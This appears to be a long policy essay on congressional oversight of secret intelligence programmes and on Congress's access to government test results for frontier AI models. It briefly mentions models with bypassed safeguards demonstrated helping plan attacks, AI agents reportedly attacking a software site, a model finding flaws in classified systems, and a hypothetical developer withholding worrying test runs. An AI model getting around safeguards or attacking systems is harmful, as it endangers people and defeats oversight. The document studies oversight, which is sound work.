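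The administration sometimes relaxed its secrecy when a wider audience suited it. In October and November 2005 the CIA, on instructions from the Vice President's office, briefed selected Republican senators who did not sit on the intelligence committee, to influence negotiations over a bill on the treatment of detainees. Most of the committee had not heard about the programme at the time. CIA officials also arranged to give classified details to journalists before they told the full committee. These disclosures do not prove that secrecy was unnecessary.

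### The Senate's staff-led study

The committee's staff eventually examined the CIA's records, which none of the briefed members had been able to do. Their review grew out of an inquiry into the destroyed tapes and formally began in March 2009. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, wrote in her foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) that a small group of staff reviewed more than six million pages by late 2012. The CIA insisted that they work in a building it had leased rather than in the committee's offices. The full study runs to more than 6,700 pages and remains classified, but the committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014.

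Feinstein thanked 20 staff members by name. If they had divided the material equally, each would have had about 300,000 pages, or about 300 per working day for four years. They presumably searched and skimmed much of it. Even so, no senator could have done that reading personally, even with a clearance.

The study found that CIA officials gave the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders inaccurate information before September 2006 and then did the same with the full committee, including about how interrogators applied the techniques and what they learned from prisoners. The staff checked the CIA's accounts of 20 of the successes it had most often credited to the techniques, and the committee called all 20 accounts "wrong in fundamental respects". In some cases, the prisoner's information had nothing to do with the success. In the rest, the agency already had the information from another source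 or had obtained it from the prisoner before using the techniques.

Staff who attended briefings had been misled too. At a briefing in March 2006, the CIA told five committee aides that it kept questioning separate from coercion, although its own records show that interrogators combined the two. The briefers also said that a prisoner named Khalid al-Masri had ties to al-Qaeda, but the CIA's inspector general later determined that the officers who questioned him had quickly concluded he was not a terrorist. Both examples come from the Senate Intelligence Committee's study, in its section on the agency's dealings with Congress. Hayden, who by then ran the CIA, testified before ten senators and 21 aides in April 2007. An appendix to the study lists many errors in his testimony.

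Republican members chose not to take part in the study, and six of them signed minority views. The staff did not interview CIA officials, because a criminal investigation into the tapes put many of them in legal jeopardy, and used transcripts of earlier interviews instead. The CIA accepted some of the study's criticisms but denied that it had set out to mislead Congress. The lack of new interviews matters more for the question of intent than for whether the CIA's statements to Congress were accurate, because the staff could compare those statements with what CIA officers were writing to each other at the time.

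### The intelligence estimate on Iraq

A different problem arose in October 2002, when Congress voted to authorise war against Iraq. Senators on the intelligence committee had asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment by the intelligence agencies, on Iraq's weapons. The agencies wrote it in weeks instead of the usual months. Any member, and any aide with the right clearance, could read the 92-page classified version.

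Few senators seem to have read the full Iraq National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), though reported counts differ. In 2004 The Washington Post, citing aides who guarded the document, reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary. Three years later, The Hill asked senators who had voted on the war, and 22 said they had read it in full (*Few senators read Iraq NIE report*). A former senior intelligence aide told the newspaper that the true number was certainly below ten. The committee's spokeswoman said nobody had kept a record.

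The lower figures are more believable. Brooks Jackson, in FactCheck's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, suspected that the figure of 22 was inflated, because by 2007 senators were embarrassed to admit they had voted for the war without reading the estimate. But the Post's figure relied on anonymous aides, and the committee later denied that the logs the Post cited existed. By either count, at least three-quarters of the Senate voted without reading the whole document.

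The full text contained dissents that a reader could have missed in the summary. Energy Department experts doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium, and thought them better suited to rockets. State Department analysts saw no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The agencies also cut caveats from the version they published, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Graham and Senator Patrick Leahy read the full estimate and voted against the war. Roberts read it and was convinced that Iraq had the weapons. Joseph Biden, who said he had read it, voted for the war.

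Reading the estimate therefore did not reliably change minds. Even a careful reader could not have found its main fault, which lay in the underlying evidence. In 2004 the Senate committee published a staff investigation of more than 500 pages. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), the investigation concluded that the key judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reporting. Reaching that conclusion in 2002 would have required comparing the estimate with the raw reports, and no senator had time to do that in the ten days before the vote.

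The Iraq case weakens the simplest argument for more staff access, because cleared aides were already allowed to read the estimate. Several senators said they had relied on staff memos and on briefings by senior officials. John Kerry did not read the full estimate because, he said, he had "got it from them straight". An aide can improve a member's judgment only if the aide reads the estimate, reports its doubts as well as its conclusions, and works for a member who wants to hear them.

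### The phone-records vote of 2011

Nine years later, members had to vote on a law whose most important use was secret and could not be learned from its text. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a counter-terrorism law passed in 2001, let the government obtain business records that were "relevant" to an investigation. From 2006 the secret surveillance court accepted that this could cover records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The NSA collected the numbers, times and durations of the calls, but not what people said.

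The section was due to expire in 2011. In February of that year the Justice Department sent both intelligence committees a short classified paper on the programme and asked them to make it available to every member of Congress. Members had to read it in a secure room and could not copy it or take their notes away. Cleared staff of the intelligence and judiciary committees and of the party leaders could read it, but members' personal aides could not. Officials would be available at set times to answer questions, so a member without a committee aide would have had to raise any doubts about the programme with the people responsible for it.

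The Senate committee invited all senators to read the paper. The House committee did not pass the invitation on to other representatives, which became known only in 2013, after Edward Snowden had revealed the programme. The committee said it had offered closed briefings instead. Dozens of representatives were first elected in November 2010, so they had not been in Congress when an earlier version was available. In May 2011 the Senate renewed the section by 72 votes to 23 and the House by 250 to 153. Ron Wyden, who could not publicly explain how the government interpreted the law, warned on the Senate floor that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out.

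In 2015 a federal appeals court held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the law did not authorise the programme. The government argued that Congress had approved the programme by renewing the section. The judges rejected this argument, partly because many members had not known about the programme. Secrecy had therefore weakened the government's own case, since it could not rely on the consent of legislators it had not informed.

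It is harder to say whether personal aides would have changed the vote. Many representatives did not even know there was anything to read. Senators who did know about the programme were divided. Feinstein, who had a full committee staff, continued to defend it after Snowden's disclosures, while Wyden, who sat on the same committee and had access to the same material, opposed it.

### Oversight bodies with their own cleared staff

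Britain, Germany and Canada each give intelligence oversight to a small body whose staff can read secret information, but none of these cases shows that having such staff is enough.

The United Kingdom's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members drawn from both houses of Parliament. In 2007 it reported finding no evidence that British agencies were complicit in American "extraordinary rendition", the secret transfer of prisoners between countries outside the legal process. In 2018 it published a much darker account of 2001 to 2010, identifying 232 cases in which British personnel appeared to have kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected mistreatment.

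The committee had cleared staff for both inquiries. For the second, it also had about 40,000 original documents and the stronger legal powers to require material that Parliament had given it in 2013. But the government would not let it question the officers who had been on the ground, and the chair, Dominic Grieve, ended the inquiry early in protest.

More recently the committee has complained that it has too few people. In 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, warned that it might have to stop work without more money, and said its resources had not kept up with the growth of the agencies. He also objected that the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, controlled the committee's staff. The committee oversees parts of that department. Giving investigators clearances helps much less if the body they are investigating can limit how many of them there are.

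Germany changed its parliamentary control panel in 2016, after the Snowden disclosures and revelations that its foreign intelligence service had used American search terms aimed at European targets. The reform created a permanent representative, a full-time official who investigates for the panel between its meetings, with the help of supporting staff. German law also lets members name cleared aides from their party groups. These aides may read the panel's files and discuss them with the member, but they normally may not attend its meetings. In the United States, a senior aide has often sat through a briefing, but nobody has read the files. The German arrangement usually keeps an expert aide from being present to notice an evasive answer, but it lets the aide check the answer afterwards.

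Problems with German surveillance law continued after the reform. In 2020 the Constitutional Court struck down the rules on the foreign intelligence service's surveillance abroad and demanded stronger independent control. Journalists and civil-liberties groups, not the panel, had brought the case.

Canada set up its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) in 2017. Unlike members of Congress, its members must obtain Top Secret clearances, and they cannot use parliamentary privilege as a defence if they reveal secrets. A permanent secretariat does the research and drafting. Ministers can withhold some information, and the prime minister can have passages removed before a report reaches Parliament.

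NSICOP has produced more detailed work than a members-only briefing can, but not all of its findings have proved accurate. In June 2024 it reported that some parliamentarians had been "semi-witting or witting" participants in foreign states' interference in Canadian politics. The report caused an uproar, partly because it did not name them. In January 2025 Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge who led a public inquiry with access to the intelligence, said she had seen no evidence of "traitors" in Parliament and found that the committee had stated some conclusions too firmly. Even cleared staff who can discover what officials left out can misread intelligence.

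### How much the missing staff explain

These cases are a poor sample of secret briefings. The public knows about the surveillance and phone-records programmes through leaks, and about the interrogation study because a committee fought to publish it. If a well-advised member persuades an agency to drop a bad idea, both may keep it secret for decades.

One such success became public in 2013, when Wyden and his colleague Mark Udall said they had spent much of 2011 pressing officials for evidence that a separate programme, which collected records of Americans' emails in bulk, was useful. They said the officials could not provide any. The NSA ended the programme in 2011, for what the government said were operational and resource reasons. Both senators had designated aides on the intelligence committee, so the episode fits the argument for staff, but the senators are not neutral witnesses to their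 own influence.

Party loyalty explains some of the silence. In February 2006, when the surveillance programme was already public, Rockefeller proposed that the committee investigate it. In *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Statement on the Senate Intelligence Committee's Failure to Vote*, Rockefeller (2006) accused Roberts of using a procedural manoeuvre to prevent a vote. The committee rejected the proposal on 7 March, and Rockefeller blamed his Republican colleagues, who he said preferred "to operate in the dark". The committee had its full professional staff at the time, but the majority did not want to use them for the investigation.

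Hayden told the inspectors general that in all the briefings on the surveillance programme, no member of either party ever suggested that the NSA stop. He had an interest in saying so, but Roberts remembered the meetings the same way. Loyalty to a Republican president does not explain why Democrats were quiet, but fear of another attack probably played a part. Feinstein recalled that political leaders and the public had encouraged the CIA to do whatever it could to prevent one. An aide would have lived through the same months and might not have advised a member to object.

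Congress did act on interrogation after more members learned of the CIA's programme. About a year after the agency briefed the full committees, House and Senate negotiators voted to restrict it to the methods in the Army's field manual. Both chambers passed the bill in February 2008, and President Bush vetoed it. But Bush had made the programme public on the day of the committee briefings, and Democrats won control of both chambers two months later. Any of these changes could have led to the vote, so it is weak evidence of the effect of the briefings alone.

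The best evidence that a lack of experts can cause a failure comes from inside the executive branch. Until May 2003 the White House let only one lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, judge whether the surveillance programme was legal. Yoo's superior did not know he was doing this. Then Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith took over and read his memoranda. Yoo had argued that Congress did not mean FISA to apply to wartime operations, but he had left out the section that permits warrantless surveillance for 15 days after a declaration of war. That section suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and set a limit. Yoo had also described parts of the programme inaccurately. The dispute that followed nearly led several senior officials to resign in March 2004, and the White House agreed to modify the programme.

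The president, the ruling party and the secrecy did not change when Philbin and Goldsmith arrived. The main change was that two additional qualified people read the papers, and they found errors that had stood for well over a year. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the limits on access had prevented an adequate legal review in the programme's early phase. Philbin and Goldsmith may also have been more sceptical than Yoo to begin with. They also had leverage that a congressional aide lacks, because the White House wanted the Justice Department to certify the programme. An aide who found the same errors could only have told a member, who would have had to decide what to do.

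Access to records seems to have mattered more than attendance at briefings. Aides attended most of the early interrogation briefings without exposing the programme's faults, and in 2006 five of them heard false statements that they could not check. Investigators found the faults when they could compare officials' claims with original documents, as the Senate staff did with the CIA's cables and the British committee did in its second inquiry. Reading those documents required trained staff. If the same holds for a secret report on an AI model, an aide who could read the test transcripts would help a member more than one who could only listen to an official summarise the results.

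## What Congress is told about government tests of AI models

An aide can check a government test of an AI model only after some account of the test leaves the agency that holds it. CAISI could publish a report, or the developer could mention the finding in its system card. Officials could describe the test at a hearing or in a briefing, and a committee could demand the documents. In 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing and gave an important decision about models' hacking skills to the director of the NSA, an agency whose work is mostly secret.

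On 5 May 2026 NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The announcement does not say how many of them CAISI had published. It describes how findings circulate inside the executive branch but does not mention Congress. Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials who work on AI and national security.

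CAISI has no founding statute that could require it to send Congress its results. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish the unit in law, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Without a report to read, members depend on what officials tell them, and findings can change in the retelling. On 11 June Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told a Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) then carried a milder account from an anonymous official, who said the model had identified vulnerabilities within hours but that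 this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

Finding a weakness in a system is much less alarming than breaking into it. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell whether Rudd overstated the result, Warner misunderstood it or the official played it down. An aide who had read the test logs could have told Warner which version was right before he spoke.

### Executive Order 14409

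President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives three departments 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The departments are the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cyber agency, CISA. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

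The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. The three departments must consult NIST's director, but the order does not name CAISI. The benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities, so it is narrower than CAISI's work. It does not include tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might act against its operators' wishes.

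Under the same section, the departments must design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether its model is covered, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get a model well before the public does, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence for new models.

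The order does not require anyone to report to Congress, whether on how many developers have taken part, which models the NSA's director has designated, or what the tests found. It expects the departments to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but sets no such expectation for legislators. Government access to a model is also subject to "nondisclosure requirements". An agency might cite these when a committee asks for results, although an executive order cannot take away Congress's constitutional powers.

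Other laws still require the executive branch to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Whether testing an American company's product counts as an intelligence activity is debatable, but the committees can ask the NSA about it either way because they oversee the agency.

The order therefore affects which committees are likely to hear about a test. The Senate Commerce and House Science committees oversee CAISI, while the NSA answers to the intelligence and armed services committees. More of the intelligence committees' aides have SCI clearances and could read a highly classified report. But those committees have few members, and their aides probably know more about spying than about machine learning. The House Homeland Security Committee also has a claim to jurisdiction through CISA. Representative Andy Ogles, who chairs its cybersecurity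 subcommittee, promised to watch how CISA carried out the order, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. The story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They also said that CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies, and that the White House had earlier told it to take down the 5 May announcement. NIST had also emailed the announcement, so removing it from the website did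 not make it secret.

The halt was supposed to last while officials implemented the order, whose main deadlines passed on 1 August. On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the unit had still not resumed publishing.

The instruction, as the Journal described it, did not forbid CAISI from showing its reports to Congress. But aides can use a published report much more easily than a secret one. Even without a clearance, they can read it at their desks, compare it with the developer's claims and ask an outside expert whether the method was sound. The halt matters most for personal aides in the House, who cannot get access to SCI and so cannot read a test report that contains it.

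The first senator known to object was a Republican. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. Budd supported a role for the NSA and called its cyber expertise "world-class". He wanted publication mainly because it helped researchers and companies. He cited reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in which CAISI had warned American businesses away from those models. He did not ask for a briefing or for the unpublished reports.

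Budd also thought the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the text is less clear. It gives the director the determination about covered models, but separately describes sharing as something the three departments do together. If a committee asks who decided to withhold an assessment, each agency could use that ambiguity to refer the committee to another.

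### Reasons for secrecy, and how far they reach

The administration has said little in public about why it wants secrecy, but some of the reasons are easy to infer. If a model has found weaknesses in a classified network, a report describing them would help an attacker until engineers fix them. A test that compares a model with the NSA's own methods could reveal what the agency can do. Publishing the tasks would also spoil them for later tests.

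Companies might also cooperate less. They voluntarily give government testers models with the safeguards removed, and a developer that expects newspapers to report the results may decline to do so.

These are good reasons to keep some reports secret, but the halt covered all of CAISI's model assessments. DeepSeek lets anyone download the models that CAISI tested, so a foreign intelligence service can repeat most of the work. CAISI could also publish a score and a description of its method without printing the attack code. It had published assessments before June, and the administration has not identified any harm from them.

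According to the Journal's sources, some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over testing, and resented an order that seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, which CAISI tests, was among the companies urging the administration to preserve the unit's power. The security concerns could still be valid, but a dispute over control of testing makes it harder to believe that the blanket ban came from a careful judgement about each report.

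Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil-liberties group, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that required "executive discretion and secrecy", to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He wanted officials to explain their decisions in public. Some test information should not be public, but most reasons for hiding it from a foreign attacker do not apply to a committee aide with a security clearance reading it in a secure room.

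### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the order's deadline. In early August they briefed a handful of technology firms on it and said they would not release it publicly, according to Semafor, which credited Axios with first reporting the decision. They also told the firms they planned to promote it at a public event later that month. The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about its reasons.

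Semafor also reported industry concern that firms left out of the meeting might not volunteer, because they knew too little about the review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The order forbids a mandatory licence, but legislators who do not know the framework's terms cannot tell whether officials are pressing companies to take part. The usual security argument is also weaker here, because a document that sets out who submits a model, when, and to whom need not contain test results, and officials could put the sensitive parts in an annex.

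On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Warner, wrote to senior officials about the government's policy on restricting access to advanced models. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Aides without clearances could read the main part of such an answer, and cleared aides could check whether the annex supported it.

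The senators had in mind the administration's 12 June order that Anthropic keep foreign nationals from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The company disabled the models for all customers. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Transformer reported that CAISI appeared to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the results seemed to have had little influence on the decision. Congress would have needed to see the results to look into whether they justified or contradicted the order.

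The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that the framework's terms were still unclear in mid-September. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was still asking officials to explain the framework. As a member of the Gang of Eight, he is one of the first people an administration would tell about a sensitive security matter, so his request suggests that officials had not explained it to Congress's leaders in any detail.

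### Reporting to the White House

In November AP reported, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story does not identify the office. The unit officially remained in the Commerce Department, and NIST's director was its acting head.

Critics told AP that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the President might bring the unit more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and Transformer's account of the June decision suggests that CAISI's findings had little influence when it worked further from the White House.

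The change could make the unit's work harder for Congress to follow. Commerce Department officials routinely testify before committees, while presidents of both parties have resisted letting their close advisers do so. An informal arrangement also leaves fewer documents for a committee to request. However, Trump has put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, and Clayton's main job requires him to deal with the intelligence committees.

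### The briefings of 2026

Companies and outside experts gave most of the known briefings on frontier models. Most of what is public about the spring sessions comes from Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. In *Scoop*, Curi (2026) covers the session that Senator Bernie Sanders arranged for September, as does Stan (2026) in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Schumer's request appears in *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.

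| Date | Host or speaker, and subject | Classified? | Members or staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately, to the House Homeland Security Committee on their new cyber models | Yes, both sessions | Committee staff |
| The same week | Demonstration for the same committee of models with their safeguards bypassed | Not reported | Members; staff not reported |
| The same week | OpenAI to several other House and Senate committees | Not reported | Not reported |
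| By 11 June | NSA director's account to Senator Warner of the Mythos tests | Not reported | Warner; nobody else reported |
| Planned for 16 September | Senator Sanders, with three outside experts, on the dangers of AI | Private; not reported as classified | Senators of both parties; staff not reported |
| Requested 14 September | Schumer, asking for senior officials to brief on model testing, China and cyberattacks | Yes | All senators; staff not specified; no date announced |

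No public account describes a briefing on an AI evaluation that excluded staff. The only two sessions that anyone has described as both classified and completed were for staff. The worry that Congress will hear about AI tests in members-only briefings is therefore based on how administrations have handled surveillance and covert action, and on the rules for clearances. But few public accounts exist, and a briefing that excluded staff might never become public.

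The April sessions followed the compromise of admitting committee staff but not personal aides. They also show that developers are willing to discuss sensitive capabilities with aides. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly briefs congressional staff on what its models can do. But the companies chose what to present, and they had an interest in how Congress regulated them. None of the reported committee briefings had CAISI or the NSA present its own test results, which the aides could have compared with the companies' claims.

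The presenters showed members how a model with its safeguards bypassed could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger afterward called what he had seen "very scary", and Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind". A demonstration like this proves that someone can bypass the safeguards, but it doesn't establish how often the method works or whether the model told its user anything that an ordinary web search would not. A technical aide would want to ask about both before advising a member to support a bill.

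For the September session, Sanders invited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software-sharing site Hugging Face. They could tell senators a good deal but could not share the government's secret results. Schumer asked senior officials, who could share them, to brief all senators on how the administration tested models before release and judged severe risks. He did not say whether each senator could bring an aide.

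Senate aides also have little chance to learn about the newest systems by using them at work. In the spring, the Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees its cybersecurity, told staff they could use three AI chat services, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). The office had not approved agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, which carry out long tasks on a computer on their own. Caution is reasonable with software that can read a senator's files, but many of the most worrying tests now involve agents, and an aide who has only used a chat window may have trouble picturing the events recorded in a test log.

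### Congress's claim to company secrets

Officials who will not volunteer a test report may argue that it contains a developer's trade secrets, as they often tell the public. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, exempts confidential business information and properly classified documents. But under Section 552(d) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the Act "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". An official can therefore use the business information exemption to refuse a reporter the settings that CAISI used to test a model, but not to refuse a congressional committee.

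Section 552(d) removes one excuse for withholding information from Congress, but it does not require officials to hand anything over. Officials may also cite the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets unless the law authorises it. Committees have long answered that a proper request from Congress provides that authorisation, and the courts have generally let agencies comply. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), an oil company sued to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee the company's confidential estimates of natural gas reserves. The federal appeals court in Washington let the commission hand them over because nothing suggested that the subcommittee would make them public. A developer would face the same difficulty if it tried to stop CAISI from sharing the developer's confidential settings with Congress.

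The Justice Department reads Section 552(d) as covering requests from a chamber or a committee, normally through its chair, but not from a member acting alone. In 2017 its lawyers went further and concluded that individual members, including a committee's senior minority member, have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or committee grants it. The appeals court had taken a broader view in *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), where it declined to treat committee chairs as the only members who speak for Congress. But on the department's view, officials could lawfully ignore both Budd's letter and the one from the five Democrats.

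A little-used law, Section 2954 of the same title, gives some power to a minority. It directs agencies to provide information requested by any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of the Senate's homeland security committee, on a matter within the committee's jurisdiction. The appeals court held in 2020 that members could sue to enforce it. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the members dropped it, and in 2023 the justices vacated the lower court's ruling, leaving it uncertain whether a court would enforce such a request.

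A subpoena has more force. The Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress may compel people to give it information it needs for legislating. Most House committee chairs can issue a subpoena on their own, while Senate committees generally require a vote or the minority's agreement. A committee can subpoena the agency or the developer, which usually has a copy of the test report and knows much more than the agency about how the model was trained. Trade secrecy or a confidentiality agreement does not normally entitle the developer to refuse.

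The President can respond to a congressional subpoena by claiming executive privilege over advice he has received, officials' internal deliberations and national-security secrets. The Justice Department also argues that the Constitution gives him control of classified information, citing *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). That case gives limited help against a committee, because it was about whether a government board could review the denial of an employee's security clearance, and the Court left room for Congress to set its own rules.

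The reported link between CAISSI and the White House could strengthen a claim of privilege. An assessment that the President's advisers requested to help him decide whether to restrict a model might well be privileged. A test report that the unit wrote for its own purposes would probably not become privileged just because someone sent the White House a copy.

A committee can face these arguments even when it goes to the company. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the telephone company AT&T for FBI letters asking it to help with national-security wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The appeals court rejected each branch's claim that its decision was final, and pushed them towards a compromise that let the subcommittee examine some of the material under restrictions. If a committee subpoenaed a developer for a classified NSA assessment, the administration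 could bring the same kind of suit.

Subpoenas are also slow to enforce. The Justice Department does not prosecute officials who withhold documents on the President's instructions, so a committee has to sue or bargain. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021. A test report delayed that long would describe a model that its developer had since replaced several times.

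Congress can often get more information by using its control of money and legislation. It could attach a reporting duty to a spending bill or the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto. It could require the report to go to named committees and their cleared staff, with an unclassified summary for everyone else. But developers give CAISI much of its access voluntarily. Unless the law also requires them to take part in the tests, they may share less if they expect every confidential detail to reach Congress.

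### What the next Congress has said it will seek

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will control the committees and their subpoena power from 3 January 2027. They have said more about regulating AI than about obtaining the government's test results. Senator John Hickenlooper wants "robust third-party evaluation requirements" and has proposed a select committee on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Chris Van Hollen, who was running against Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, backed the idea. Ron Wyden wanted to see the details first, and Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". Schumer's spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation".

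A select committee could help with access to secret evaluations if its founding resolution provided for that access. It could hire a few people who understand model testing and sponsor their clearances, so that members would not have to choose between the intelligence committees' cleared aides and the Commerce and Science committees' knowledge of technology. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues for a committee drawn from both chambers. The paper focuses mainly on the danger of AI systems that automate AI research.

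Some advocates worry that the new majority will work too much in private. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticise the nine AI forums that Schumer held for senators in 2023, where executives spoke without the public or the press present. They believe the secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills, though they also report that Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Their complaint is about general policy discussions, most of which Congress could hold in public. It is a weaker objection to a private briefing on an unpatched weakness in a government network.

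Schumer's September request for a classified briefing on model testing is the clearest sign of what the new majority might pursue, and he will be better able to insist on it if he leads the Senate. So far, other investigations have attracted more attention. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a list of what lawmakers say they will investigate in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The entries from 24 November to 1 December mostly concern the chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive, and none mentions CAISSI or its unpublished reports.

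## How far should a regulator's experts see into an AI developer?

When a congressional committee asks CAISI for a test report, the government already has the report, but a regulator's technical staff often need evidence that only the developer holds, such as the log of a failed safety test, details of the training data, or the model itself. Whether they should see it depends on whether the law should require a developer to open its files and on who should read them, two questions that people often treat as one.

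Some people want regulators to have a legal right to inspect AI developers, while others want access by agreement. Others would leave inspections to private assessors under state supervision, or give them to security agencies. These positions overlap. For example, a politician can want a compulsory review by a security agency, and a developer can grant access voluntarily while asking Congress to require the same of its rivals.

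### A right to inspect

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed one of the broadest rights of inspection. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their bill would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models before release and require developers to supply code, training data and model weights on request. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model. Blumenthal said companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing.

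The main argument for such a right is that a regulator cannot check a developer's claims using only the evidence the developer selects. Suppose a company tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons eight times, with different prompts and tools. Two runs give worrying results, and the company submits only the other six. The regulator's staff could check every page, find no mistake and still reach the wrong conclusion. To find the missing runs, they would need a list of all the tests and enough access to the company's systems to confirm that the list was complete.

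Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded in writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Opponents of a right to inspect can point to the danger of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Even with a legal right to see the files, inspectors who need a developer's engineers to explain the material may gradually adopt the engineers' view of which risks matter, and some may hope to work for the company one day.

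A regulator could reduce its dependence on developers by hiring more experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes giving the Commerce Department a federally funded research centre, which could compete with industry for staff more easily than an ordinary government office.

Some evidence also suggests that a reviewer can work closely with a developer without becoming lenient. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered the dangers of automating AI research. METR had seen some unpublished evidence through its other work with the company, but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusions. Among other problems, it criticised the sample size and framing of an internal survey on how staff used the company's models. This is only one case,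 and METR had no power to stop Anthropic from selling anything. An agency with that power would face much more pressure from the company and its allies in government.

### Access by agreement

American policy is closest to this position. Testing under President Trump's June executive order is voluntary. The accord he presented to technology companies in September is also voluntary, and it encouraged them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

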